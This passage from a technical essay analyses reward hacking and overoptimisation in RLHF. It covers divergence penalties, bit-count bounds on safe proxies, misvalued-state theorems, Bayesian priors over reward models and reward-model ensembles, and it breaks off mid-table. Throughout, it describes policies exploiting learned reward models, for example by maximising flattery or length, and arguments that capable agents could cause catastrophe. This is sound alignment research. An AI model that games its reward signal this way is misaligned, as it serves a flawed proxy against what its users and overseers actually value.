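Best-of-n sampling is a convenient test because its divergence depends only on n. If a prompt has many possible replies and no two scores tie, χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If the proxy scores also follow a bell curve, the guarantee is positive up to n = 4 for ρ = 0.48, up to n = 11 for ρ = 0.7, and up to about n = 40 for ρ = 0.87. By the earlier yardstick, the most accurate reward model that Razin and colleagues trained has a correlation of 0.48 on the policy's own replies, and Skywork-Reward-V2 has a correlation of 0.87 on JudgeBench.

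Experiments have found gains far beyond these limits. If the true and proxy scores are jointly normal with ρ = 0.7, best-of-16 sampling raises the true reward by 1.24 standard deviations, although the theorem guarantees no gain. The bound has to allow for the worst case, in which all the variation in the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain lowers the policy's true reward.

Policy training moves further from the starting policy than best-of-n sampling does, and the guarantee soon becomes useless. The chi-squared divergence is at least e^KL − 1, so a KL divergence of 8 implies a χ² of at least 2,980. With ρ = 0.7, the proxy gain would have to exceed 39 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement in true reward. Ordinary training against a reward model must therefore succeed for reasons that the correlation alone does not capture.

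The theorem is more useful for choosing a penalty. A chi-squared penalty grows much more than a KL penalty when a policy makes rare replies common. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, the new policy's KL divergence is about 0.02, but its chi-squared divergence is about a million.

### What happened in the experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties on a language model and in four simulations, where a policy managed traffic, set pandemic lockdown rules, gave insulin to a patient, or watered tomatoes. In the language-model experiment, the policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million, and a reward model with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five random seeds, using the best penalty strength for each method.

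| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
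| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but optimising it without a penalty left the true reward well below its starting point. Optimising the same proxies with a suitable penalty improved the true reward.

A penalty on actions compares the two policies' choices in each state, while a penalty on visit counts also compares which states they reach. The difference matters in the insulin simulation, where slightly smaller doses at every step add up to dangerous glucose levels. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty in a very general class of penalties on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in every environment. The two penalties are identical for a language model that answers single prompts, but they may differ when a model uses tools or holds long conversations.

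The language model gained little from either penalty. With the chi-squared penalty, the true reward rose by 0.57, whereas it fell by 7.21 without a penalty. An AI judge preferred the resulting policy to the reference policy in a median of 52.8% of comparisons, against 51.5% with the KL penalty. The chi-squared penalty had a clearer advantage in reliability. The median true reward exceeded that of the reference policy at five of the nine strengths tested, compared with two for the KL penalty. Even at the best strength, one of the five runs with a KL penalty ended with a win rate of 12%.

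These results support the choice of penalty more than they support the bound. The true reward can rise even when the bound is negative, so an improvement doesn't show that the theorem guaranteed it. The researchers also picked the best penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which a developer cannot do. Under the theorem, the strength should be proportional to √(1 − ρ²), but calculating this requires knowing ρ. The language model's "true" reward was itself a learned reward model, and the researchers found that a policy could exploit it if optimised hard enough against it.

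### Does a learned reward model have the required correlation?

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a learned reward model normally does carry information about the true reward. They prove that if its mean squared error on the reference policy's replies is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, then its correlation with the true reward, ρ, is at least 1 − ε. A reward model that generalises well to new replies from the same policy should meet this condition. However, the proof uses error relative to the true reward, while developers can measure error only relative to annotators' judgments. If annotators overrate agreement with the user, a reward model can predict their choices very well and still have a lower ρ than its accuracy suggests.

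The definition also needs a small change for preference data. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of each prompt's reward scale, and large differences between the zero points can bring ρ close to zero without changing how the reward model ranks policies. Subtracting each reward's average for each prompt under the reference policy before computing ρ fixes this. The proof still works because the policy cannot influence which prompts it receives.

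With this correction, the assumption is plausible for current reward models and rules out most random proxies. It allows errors of any size outside the reference policy's usual behaviour, which is realistic, but as a result the guarantee covers only small changes to the policy.

### How many bits does a safe proxy need?

Marklund and colleagues study an agent that departs completely from familiar behaviour. The designer specifies a proxy before the agent learns how its environment works. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Rewards depend only on the outcome, which may be an entire future history. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about.

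Here, the proxy's information is measured by its mutual information with the true reward, which is the average number of bits we learn about one by observing the other. If the proxy depends on the true reward only through a k-bit message from the designer, the mutual information is at most k bits.

Their Theorem 1 gives the number of bits that a safe proxy needs in terms of three quantities:

- V is the safety threshold, and an expected true reward below V counts as catastrophic.
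- b is a baseline, equal to the average true reward from optimising a proxy with no information plus half the standard deviation of that reward.
- a is the highest attainability of any outcome. Attainability is the greatest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can bring the outcome about, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible.

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that they are independent of what the agent can attain. If the agent's expected true reward is at least V, then

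mutual information ≥ (1/a) · [V · log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) · log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))].

With V = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the expression in square brackets is 2.33 bits. If a is one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits about the true reward.

A special case shows where the product comes from. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, and all outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest. For an even chance of a safe result, the top-ranked outcome must be safe in half of the groups, compared with 1% of them under an uninformed proxy. Raising the rate from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits of information per group. Since the rewards are independent, what the designer reveals about one group doesn't help with the others, so the million groups together require at least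 2.33 million bits.

A comparison label is a choice between two replies, so it carries at most one bit. If annotators err at random on 15% of pairs, it carries at most 0.39 bits, and 2.3 million bits would then require about 6 million comparisons. The 300,000 comparisons in the largest experiments of Aouad and colleagues would be too few. The 26 million used for Skywork-Reward-V2 could be enough by this count, although many labels repeat information that others already provide. If the attainability were one in a billion, no existing preference dataset would be nearly large enough.

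Marklund and colleagues expect such tiny attainabilities in practice. Their example is a coding agent that runs a power grid's software. An outcome for this agent is the complete record of future requests, data and logs, and any particular record is extremely unlikely to be attainable. They conclude that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, and that this applies to any objective that current industrial methods produce.

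### Independence moves to the true reward

This conclusion depends heavily on the independence assumption. The proxy is drawn at random in the genericity result, whereas in Theorem 1 of Marklund and colleagues the true reward is drawn at random, and its values on similar outcomes are as unrelated as its values on completely different ones. Knowing that a reply is excellent would then not help predict the value of the same reply with one comma removed. Learned reward models work on new prompts only because people tend to value similar replies similarly.

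Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and relax the assumption in Theorem 2. They divide the outcomes into known cells, with the same true reward throughout each cell and independent rewards in different cells. The bound has the same form, but a is now the highest attainability of any cell, where a cell's attainability is the probability that a capable agent can reach some outcome in it.

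How much this helps depends on whether similar outcomes are attainable together. Suppose each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and each cell contains 10 million outcomes. If the outcomes in a cell are attainable independently, the agent can almost always reach at least one of them, and the requirement falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2.3. If they are all attainable or all unattainable, the requirement doesn't fall. Marklund and colleagues consider the second case more natural and conclude that generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem. They present that case as an extreme simplification, and real environments presumably fall between the two.

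A language model that answers single prompts is a much easier case. It can give any reply it likes, so the attainability of a prompt and a reply together is the probability of the prompt. If we take 0.5 as the true reward we hope for, as the proof allows, the bound for a million equally likely prompts with independent rewards is again 2.3 million bits, or 2.3 bits per prompt. But if the prompts belong to 1,000 kinds, and the same type of reply is good for every prompt of a kind, Theorem 2 requires only about 2,300 bits, which a modest preference dataset could supply. The theorems are therefore a stronger warning about agents that act in the world over long periods than about chatbots.

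### Does pretraining supply the missing bits?

In this theory, the message includes everything through which the proxy depends on the true reward, whether or not it takes the form of comparisons. People's preferences influence what they write, so a reward model built on a pretrained language model also receives information about the true reward through the pretraining text.

A large text corpus could supply enough bits even if each token carried very little information about the true reward. With a trillion tokens, supplying 2.3 million bits would require each token to carry 0.0000023 bits that no other token repeated, and supplying 2.3 billion would require 0.0023 bits per token. Text also contains information about how the world works, and therefore about which outcomes are likely to be attainable. A proxy that reflects this knowledge violates the assumption that the designer specifies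 it without knowing the environment. It would need fewer bits because it has to cover fewer possibilities.

It is less clear whether these bits end up in the reward model's scores. Pretraining does shape the scores, but reward models built on Llama and on Gemma inherit different value leanings, and these can't both consist entirely of information about the same true reward. Much of the pretraining text also expresses values that the designers would reject.

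A proxy can also be unsafe even if it carries many bits of information about the true reward. For example, the negative of the true reward contains all the information about the true reward, but optimising it produces the worst possible result. Theorem 1 gives only a necessary condition, so it can show that a proxy has too little information but not that it has enough.

### A little optimisation with very little information

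Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result about limited optimisation. In their setting, an agent starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies and incurs a KL penalty for moving away from this starting point. For any positive number of bits, there is a proxy with at most that much information about the true reward and a level of optimisation at which the agent does better than any uninformed policy. This requires only that the starting policies differ in true reward with positive probability.

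The proof uses the proxy η · R + noise, where R is the true reward and η is small. Shrinking η makes the proxy's information about R arbitrarily small. As the agent begins to optimise, its true reward rises at a rate of η times the average variance of the true reward among the starting policies, which is positive.

More generally, for any KL-regularised optimum, the rate at which the true reward initially changes equals the covariance of the true and proxy rewards at the starting point. So if the correlation defined by Laidlaw and colleagues is computed separately for each prompt and is positive, optimising the proxy always raises the true reward at first, however weak the correlation. This explains why even crude reward models produce early gains. It doesn't show how large the gains are or when they end, and for a small η the useful amount of optimisation may be tiny.

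### A cap on the share of misvalued states

Cross and colleagues seem to make a much stronger assumption. In their simplest model, the world has finitely many states and values lie on a scale from 0 to 1. Training guarantees that the agent's value function exactly matches the human one in all but a share β of the states. They ask whether an agent that meets this condition could still have a catastrophic value function, meaning one for which unlimited optimisation drives expected human value to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting distribution and the method of optimisation.

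Let N be the number of states.

- Theorem 4.1: if human values are not constant and no state has the perfect value 1, a catastrophic value function passes the test exactly when β ≥ 1/N.
- Theorem 4.2: if human values take at least three different levels and m states have the value 1, a catastrophic value function passes exactly when β ≥ (m + 1)/N.

The proof of Theorem 4.1 uses an agent that assigns a value of 1 to the state humans value least. This single error makes the agent prefer that state to every other. In a railway example with four settings of two switches, humans value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1 is wrong about only a quarter of the states. Perfect states, which humans value at 1, provide some protection because the agent must also undervalue every one of them. With a million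 states, of which 1,000 are perfect, a catastrophic value function needs at least 1,001 errors.

In a continuous version, no level of error is safe. Suppose the states fill a cube, value functions are continuous, and the probability that the agent's values differ from human values by more than α is below β. However small α and β are, some catastrophic value function satisfies these conditions. It closely follows human values except in a small region around the worst state, where it has a spike.

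These theorems show that each class of accurate proxies contains a catastrophic one. Like the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, they don't imply that a typical accurate proxy is catastrophic. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe the proxy with the spike as not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. They write that finding the probability of a catastrophe would require a prior over proxies, and they suggest one that favours simple functions.

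Taken literally, the finite model fits learned reward models badly, because a reward model almost never gives a reply exactly its true score. The continuous version, which allows a tolerance, fits better. It shows that high accuracy on a sample of replies can't rule out disaster under unlimited optimisation, because the sample may miss a spike in the learned reward. But training would have to produce such a spike at one of the worst replies, and the theorem doesn't show that this is likely.

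Cross and colleagues also study a more structured error, in which the agent values all the same attributes as humans and always prefers more of each, but trades them off differently. For example, a restaurant agent might value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet sacrifice all satisfaction to serve more meals. At worst, optimisation then leads to the state humans value least on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. This limit rules out many bad outcomes. Learned reward models don't fully fit this case, because they also reward features that people don't value, such as padding.

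### The same error rate with different errors

The share of misvalued states leaves out how the errors relate to one another. Suppose there are a million states, the best has a true value of 0.9, and the proxy misvalues a random 1% of them. Each of these 10,000 states gets a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. We can compare two priors that differ only in whether the draws are separate:

- Independent errors: each misvalued state gets its own draw.
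- One shared error: all 10,000 states form a block and get the same draw.

If the errors are independent, about 1,000 misvalued states score above 0.9. The probability that none does is 0.9^10,000, or less than one in 10^457, so the state the proxy scores highest is almost certainly a misvalued one. If the misvalued states all share one error, one of them scores highest only if that single draw is above 0.9, which has a probability of about 0.1.

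The outcome is usually not catastrophic in the strict sense in either case. With independent errors, the state the proxy ranks highest is random, so if one state is worse than all others, the probability that it ranks highest is one in a million. How bad a random state is likely to be depends on the average true value of the states. If that average is 0.6, full optimisation yields about 0.6 with independent errors and 0.87 on average with the shared error. If nearly all states are worthless and the average is 0.01, as in the scenario of Marklund and colleagues, the figures are 0.01 and 0.81.

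The gap appears only under strong optimisation. Suppose the agent samples n states at random and picks the one the proxy scores highest. If the sample contains a misvalued state that scores above 0.9, the agent is certain to pick a misvalued state. The table shows the probability that the sample contains one.

| States sampled | Independent errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
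| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 10% |

However, a policy can exploit shared errors while diverging less from the reference policy. If the reference policy visits all states equally often, moving entirely into the block gives a KL divergence of 4.6 and a chi-squared divergence of 99. Moving entirely to the 1,000 states that independent errors raise above 0.9 gives 6.9 and 999, and moving to the single state with the highest proxy reward gives 13.8 and 999,999. A divergence penalty that keeps a policy away from independent errors may therefore still allow it to exploit a shared one.

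Learned reward models seem to have both shared and scattered errors. Their bias towards long replies affects huge numbers of replies, while the errors that change with the random seed look more scattered. If most of the error is shared, optimising against a given reward model may cause no serious harm even when the optimisation is strong, but when it does cause harm, a small change in the policy is enough. If most of the error is scattered, light optimisation is fairly safe, but unlimited optimisation almost always picks a misvalued reply.

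## What prior over proxies do preference data and pretraining supply?

The reward functions that training tends to produce determine whether a reward model's errors are mostly shared or mostly scattered. Preference comparisons make some reward functions far more likely than others. Where the comparisons are uninformative, the result depends on the initial network, and so, for a fine-tuned language model, on its pretraining. Bayes' rule describes how the influences of the comparisons and the initial network combine.

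### What comparisons can determine

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of a reply, such as its accuracy, length and tone:

r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y),

where φ(x, y) lists the features and w lists their weights. For comparison i, let u_i be the features of the chosen reply minus those of the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry model gives this label a probability of σ(w · u_i). The posterior, which is the distribution over weights given the data, is then

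p(w | data) ∝ p(w) · σ(w · u₁) · σ(w · u₂) · … · σ(w · u_N).

Suppose no two compared replies differ in a direction v, so that v · u_i = 0 for every i. Adding a multiple of v to w changes the prior p(w) but none of the other factors. If the prior is Gaussian, with equal variances and no correlations between the weights, the posterior along v is the same as the prior, however many comparisons the developers collect.

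In the other directions the data do narrow the distribution, and the Laplace approximation shows by how much. It replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring a reward model's uncertainty, applies it to a linear output layer whose weights each have a prior variance of 1/λ. For Bradley–Terry comparisons, the inverse of the Gaussian's covariance matrix is

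H = λI + the sum over i of p_i(1 − p_i) · u_i u_iᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and p_i is the probability that the reward model at the peak gives to label i. Each comparison therefore adds precision (the inverse of variance) only along u_i, the direction in which its two replies differ.

For example, suppose developers collect 10,000 comparisons in which the replies differ by 1 in quality and by 0.01 in a second feature, and the two differences are uncorrelated. If the true weight on quality is 1, p_i(1 − p_i) is about 0.2. If both weights have a prior standard deviation of 1, the posterior standard deviation is 0.02 for quality but 0.91 for the second feature. Reducing the second feature's standard deviation to 0.1 would take about 5 million comparisons of this kind, or about 500 in which the replies also differ by 1 in the second feature.

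If a set has probability zero under the prior, it also has probability zero under the posterior, however much data there is. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) uses this fact to extend a result about randomly initialised transformers to trained ones. The same fact applies to reward functions, so if the set of proxies equivalent to the true reward has prior probability zero, its posterior probability is also zero.

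### The same data under three priors

Suppose the true weights are 1 on quality and −0.2 on flattery, which people slightly dislike. Flattery can range from 0 to 10, but all the replies in the dataset contain about the same amount. The comparisons then fix the learned weight on quality at about 1, while the weight on flattery is still practically a draw from the prior.

A full optimiser makes quality as high as possible. It also sets flattery to 10 if the learned weight on flattery is positive and to 0 if it is negative. The best level of flattery is 0, so a positive weight lowers true reward by 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, and the expected loss is twice the probability of a positive weight. In the table, N(m, s²) is the normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s.

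| Prior on the second weight | Probability that the optimiser maximises flattery | Expected loss | Probability that the proxy is hackable |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1 |
| N(0.5, 0.25²) | 0.98 | 1.95 | 1 |
| N(−0.3, 0.25²) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 1 |

The proxy is equivalent to the true reward only if the second weight is exactly −0.2 times the first, which has probability zero under all three priors. The genericity result is therefore the same in every row, but the expected loss varies by a factor of more than eight.

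An informative prior can raise or lower the risk. Of the first two priors, the second is more dangerous, although its draws are usually closer to the true value of −0.2. Their root-mean-square distance from that value is 0.74, compared with 1.02 under the first prior. But a full optimiser responds only to the sign of the second weight, and draws from the second prior nearly always have the wrong sign.

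These losses are relative to the best possible policy, so a loss doesn't always mean that training did harm. Suppose the reference policy never flatters. If optimisation raises quality by 3, a policy that flatters as much as possible is still 1 point better than the reference policy. If quality rises by only 1, it is 1 point worse.

Light optimisation is nearly harmless under any of the three priors, and the prior matters only once the policy produces replies unlike those in the data. When a feature follows a bell curve under the reference policy, the KL-regularised optimum shifts its average by its weight times its variance, divided by β. If the compared replies are independent samples from the reference policy, the differences of 1 in quality and 0.01 in flattery imply variances of about 0.5 and 0.00005. With β = 1 and weights of 1 on quality and 0.5 on flattery, quality rises by 0.5 and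 flattery by 0.000025.

### How pretraining sets the prior

The prior on flattery could be centred on 0.5 even though developers who initialise an output layer at random normally centre its weights on zero. The output layer receives the pretrained network's internal state, which may mix quality and flattery, rather than receiving each as a separate input.

Suppose the state has two coordinates:

- z₁ = quality + 0.5 · flattery
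- z₂ = 0.25 · flattery

The score is w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, and both weights start as draws from N(0, 1). Flattery hardly varies in the comparisons, so the compared replies differ almost only in z₁. Training therefore moves w₁ to about 1 and leaves w₂ near its initial value. The reward model's weight on flattery, 0.5w₁ + 0.25w₂, is then distributed as N(0.5, 0.25²), the second prior in the table. The same procedure gives the third prior if the network represents quality − 0.3 · flattery in its first coordinate, and the first prior if it represents the two features separately on the same scale.

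This shows how two base models could give different reward models from the same comparisons. It may also help explain why Christian and colleagues found different leanings in reward models built on Llama and Gemma. Real training usually changes the internal states too, but when the parameter changes are small, the score is approximately linear in them. The same argument then applies with a much longer list of features, all fixed by the checkpoint.

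There is some evidence that real reward models have weights with the wrong sign. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested this with counterfactual pairs, in which a rewritten reply has more of one superficial feature but the same content as the original. On average, such features had a correlation of +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. This could come from the preference data rather than pretraining, because the features may be unevenly distributed between chosen and rejected replies.

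The sign of the weight on length can also differ between reward models. *One Bias After Another* compared correct answers to mathematics questions with wordier versions of the same answers. An older reward model favoured the wordier versions, while state-of-the-art reward models sometimes penalised them. Developers may have caused this penalty by correcting too strongly for length. Forcing the weight on length towards zero is also a choice of prior, and it can be a bad one. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study in which two such corrections both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer reply.

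### Which functions do networks favour?

A more general approach is to measure the prior directly by drawing a network's parameters at random and recording which function it computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this for a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions.

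Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to 10 billion parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. A function's probability was roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank, which implies that the most common function appears in about 1% of draws. If all functions were equally likely, each would appear about once in 3 × 10^38 draws. Extrapolating to the rarest functions, they estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions were all simple, meaning that a standard compression method could considerably shorten the list of each function's 128 outputs. Drawing the parameters from a different distribution hardly changed the result.

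In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether this prior, which describes networks with random parameters, still applies after training. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment until each classified all its training examples correctly, and recorded how often each labelling of a test set occurred. They then estimated how often random parameters that fit the training examples would give the same labels. The two frequencies agreed closely for several architectures and for datasets of images and film reviews. Changing the optimiser or the batch size had only a secondary effect on the frequencies. A trained network was therefore approximately a random draw from the posterior, which is the prior restricted to networks that fit the training examples.

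However, simple functions and good generalisation might go together in these experiments for some other reason. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by varying the strength of the bias towards simple functions. In networks with tanh activations, a wider distribution of initial weights weakens this bias. They trained such networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. Networks with the weaker bias made significantly more errors when the target function was simple, and all the networks did badly when it was very complex. A learner that picked at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

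Even with the weaker bias, the simplest functions in that network were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions grows exponentially with their complexity, so the network still mostly produced complex ones. A prior over reward models can likewise give each good reward function more probability than each bad one, yet give most of its total probability to bad ones because there are so many more of them.

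Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also have a simplicity bias. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews studies that found this bias in networks before any training, and found it to be stronger in transformers than in an older kind of language network. The 2026 paper on Boolean functions proves a version of it for randomly initialised transformers. Some functions are so sensitive that, at every input, there is a single bit that would change the output if flipped. The paper shows that the parameter settings that produce such functions have measure zero. According to *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), the common practice of penalising large weights is already a strong prior in favour of functions that a short program can compute.

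### Simple is not the same as harmless

A simplicity prior helps only if the true reward is simpler than the alternatives that fit the data. Suppose in every compared pair, the reply that is better by one unit is also longer by one unit. The data then determine the sum of the weights on quality and length, but not the individual weights. A reward model that puts all the weight on length fits as well as one that puts it all on quality, and length is much simpler to compute.

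*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that, in machine learning generally, a simple solution to a hard problem probably relies on superficial features that work only in the training setting. It proposes first training a deliberately weak network and treating whatever that network can learn as a possible shortcut. The same method could work for preference data. If a tiny network can predict a comparison's label from length and formatting alone, a larger reward model can fit that label without learning about quality.

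Other recent work questions how much simplicity explains. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) found real tasks on which the usual simplicity bias is not the best, and showed that the bias depends on design choices, especially the activation function. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the classical proofs link good generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models, and that nobody has proved a corresponding result for the simplicity of an individual model. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) objects to treating the prior that Mingard and colleagues measured in 2025 as a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity. It argues that Bayesian analysis is useful because it identifies a learner's restrictive assumptions, and that a neural network's prior is one such assumption among many.

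None of these experiments sampled reward models. Most used small networks with random starting parameters and noise-free labels, and trained them until they made no mistakes. Developers train reward models differently in all these respects. The results make it plausible that training resembles a draw from a posterior, but we can't infer from them where the posterior for a language reward model is centred.

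### The parallel with no-free-lunch theorems

The genericity result is closely related to the no-free-lunch theorems in learning theory. According to one of these theorems, if all ways of labelling the examples are equally likely, every learning algorithm averages 50% accuracy on unseen binary labels. According to another, every algorithm does badly on some task that a different algorithm does perfectly. The first theorem depends on a uniform prior over tasks, while the second claims only that such a task exists for each algorithm.

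Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, argue that the uniform prior makes the first theorem nearly irrelevant in practice, because almost all uniformly drawn labels are incompressible while real datasets compress well. The probability that any program could shorten a random list of 1,000 binary labels by at least 100 bits is below 2^−99. Networks also favour the kind of structure found in real data. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data on topics such as airline delays into images and found that networks designed for photographs still preferred the correct labels to random ones. GPT-3 strongly favoured simple number sequences, and so did language models with random parameters.

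They also give a formula that shows what a good prior is worth. If a function has prior probability P, then with probability 1 − δ its error rate on new examples exceeds its error rate on n training examples by at most

√((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For a reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons, with δ = 5%, a prior probability of 2^−100 limits the excess to 6 percentage points. With a prior probability of 2^−10,000, the limit is 59 points, which is useless. The formula requires a prior that does not depend on the comparisons.

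The parallel with hackability is only partial. Replacing the uniform prior with a realistic one makes the 50% conclusion false, but the genericity result holds for every prior with a density. The formula also covers only new examples from the same source as the training data. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish this kind of generalisation from failures on unfamiliar or adversarial inputs, and a policy that optimises a reward model produces such inputs. A reward model can therefore have a prior that suits its comparisons perfectly and still have the second prior on flattery.

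### What Bayesian reward models add

One can also try to compute the distribution over reward models for a given reward model and use it during optimisation. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies the Laplace approximation to a small set of weights added to a language model, which gives each reply a bell curve of possible rewards rather than a single score. The method subtracts a penalty that grows with the width of the curve, so a policy gains less from replies whose rewards are uncertain.

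The penalty matters because the most obvious use of the posterior can make things worse. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that under a common probabilistic reading of KL-regularised training, averaging over an uncertain reward r gives an effective reward of

β · log(average of exp(r/β)).

For a normal distribution, this equals the mean plus the variance divided by 2β, so greater uncertainty raises it. Under the first prior on flattery, the reward for a maximally flattering reply has a variance of 100, which adds 50 when β = 1.

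Using the posterior mean, on the other hand, often changes nothing. A reply's advantage is how far its score is above or below that of the policy's other replies. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), replacing the advantage with its posterior mean gives an existing training method. But the posterior also gives the probability that the estimated advantage has the wrong sign, in which case training pushes the policy the wrong way. If the estimate is two posterior standard deviations from zero, this probability is about 2.3%.

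A second use is to decide which comparisons to collect. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) keeps the language model frozen, computes a posterior over the roughly 512 parameters of an output layer, and collects human comparisons of pairs whose answers would be informative. In the earlier calculation, choosing comparisons well reduces the number needed from 5 million to 500. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead proposes a reward model that updates its posterior from a few examples supplied when it is used.

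These methods can only be as good as the priors they assume. Researchers choose a zero-centred Gaussian over the output layer for convenience, not from measurements of how reward models vary. Because this prior covers only the output layer, it leaves out uncertainty about pretraining. If the frozen network represents quality and flattery mixed together, the posterior for the weight on flattery can be N(0.5, 0.25²), which gives a 98% probability that the weight is positive. Subtracting one standard deviation from each reply's reward then still leaves an optimiser with a net reward of 0.25 per unit of flattery, and the penalty has to exceed two standard deviations before the optimiser stops flattering.

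### Ensembles as samples

An ensemble is a group of separately trained reward models, in effect a small sample from the distribution over proxies. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random initialisation of the output layer and the order of the data. They combined the models' scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the comparisons, and in some runs the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

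With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, taking the lowest score or penalising variance eliminated overoptimisation, while taking the plain average still led to some when the labels were noisy. All three methods improved the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the gain.

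The flattery example shows when this should work. The table gives the expected loss under full optimisation if the five members' second weights are independent draws from the prior.

| Prior on the second weight | One reward model | Average of five | Lowest of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| N(0.5, 0.25²) | 1.95 | 2.0 | 1.78 |
| N(−0.3, 0.25²) | 0.23 | 0.01 | less than 0.001 |

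Under the first prior, taking the lowest score nearly eliminates the loss, because the chance that all five weights are positive is only 1 in 32. Under the second prior, taking the lowest score barely helps, and averaging makes the loss almost certain.

If pretraining sets the centre of the prior, an ensemble whose members share a pretrained network can't reveal that the centre is wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether varying the pretraining seed across members helps, compared with varying only the fine-tuning seed. They used a single reward model and each kind of ensemble to pick the best of 64 summaries, then had a larger reward model compare each pick with an ordinary summary. The pick won 85.3% of the time with the single reward model, 87.3% with the fine-tuning ensemble and 90% with the pretraining ensemble. They suggest that shared errors, such as the preference for lists,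 remain because ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the training data but underestimate it far away, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

The seed is only one of the things that differ between pretraining runs. Li (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, found that a transformer's random initial parameters already make it favour certain tokens, and that traces of this survive extensive training well enough to tell otherwise identical models apart. The result doesn't show that these lasting effects concern anything people value. Different companies also use different text and architectures, so the distribution over the reward models that developers build is probably wider than the one over seeds.

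### An experiment that would estimate the distribution

Researchers could estimate the distribution by training many reward models and observing what happens when policies optimise them. For example, crossing five pretraining runs, four independently collected sets of comparisons and three fine-tuning seeds would give 60 reward models. The researchers would train policies against each reward model at five levels of optimisation pressure. People who had not labelled the training data would then compare the policies' replies with those of the reference policy, ideally with more time and better tools than the original annotators had.

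The result would be 60 curves of true reward against KL divergence. Their average would show whether learned reward models tend to make true reward decline and at what KL divergence, and their spread would show how much the curves depend on pretraining, the comparisons and chance. Adding counterfactual pairs like those in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* would also give 60 estimates of the weight reward models put on each suspected feature, which researchers could compare with the weight people give it.

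Existing studies have done parts of this. Eisenstein and colleagues varied both kinds of seed and optimised policies, but used one set of comparisons per task and had larger models judge the results. One judge was a reward model trained on the same comparisons as the proxies. A second judge, not trained on them, detected more reward hacking, which is a good reason to want human judgements. Christian and colleagues varied the base model and the comparisons, but kept the random seeds fixed and trained no policies. Coste and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning seed and scored the results with a gold reward model. None of the three studies crossed all the factors or collected new human judgements of the optimised policies.

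The table gives rough costs for models with 3 billion parameters. It assumes $2 per hour for an A100 graphics processor running at 40% of its peak speed, $1 per human judgement, and 100 processor hours per policy.

| Part | Quantity | Approximate cost |
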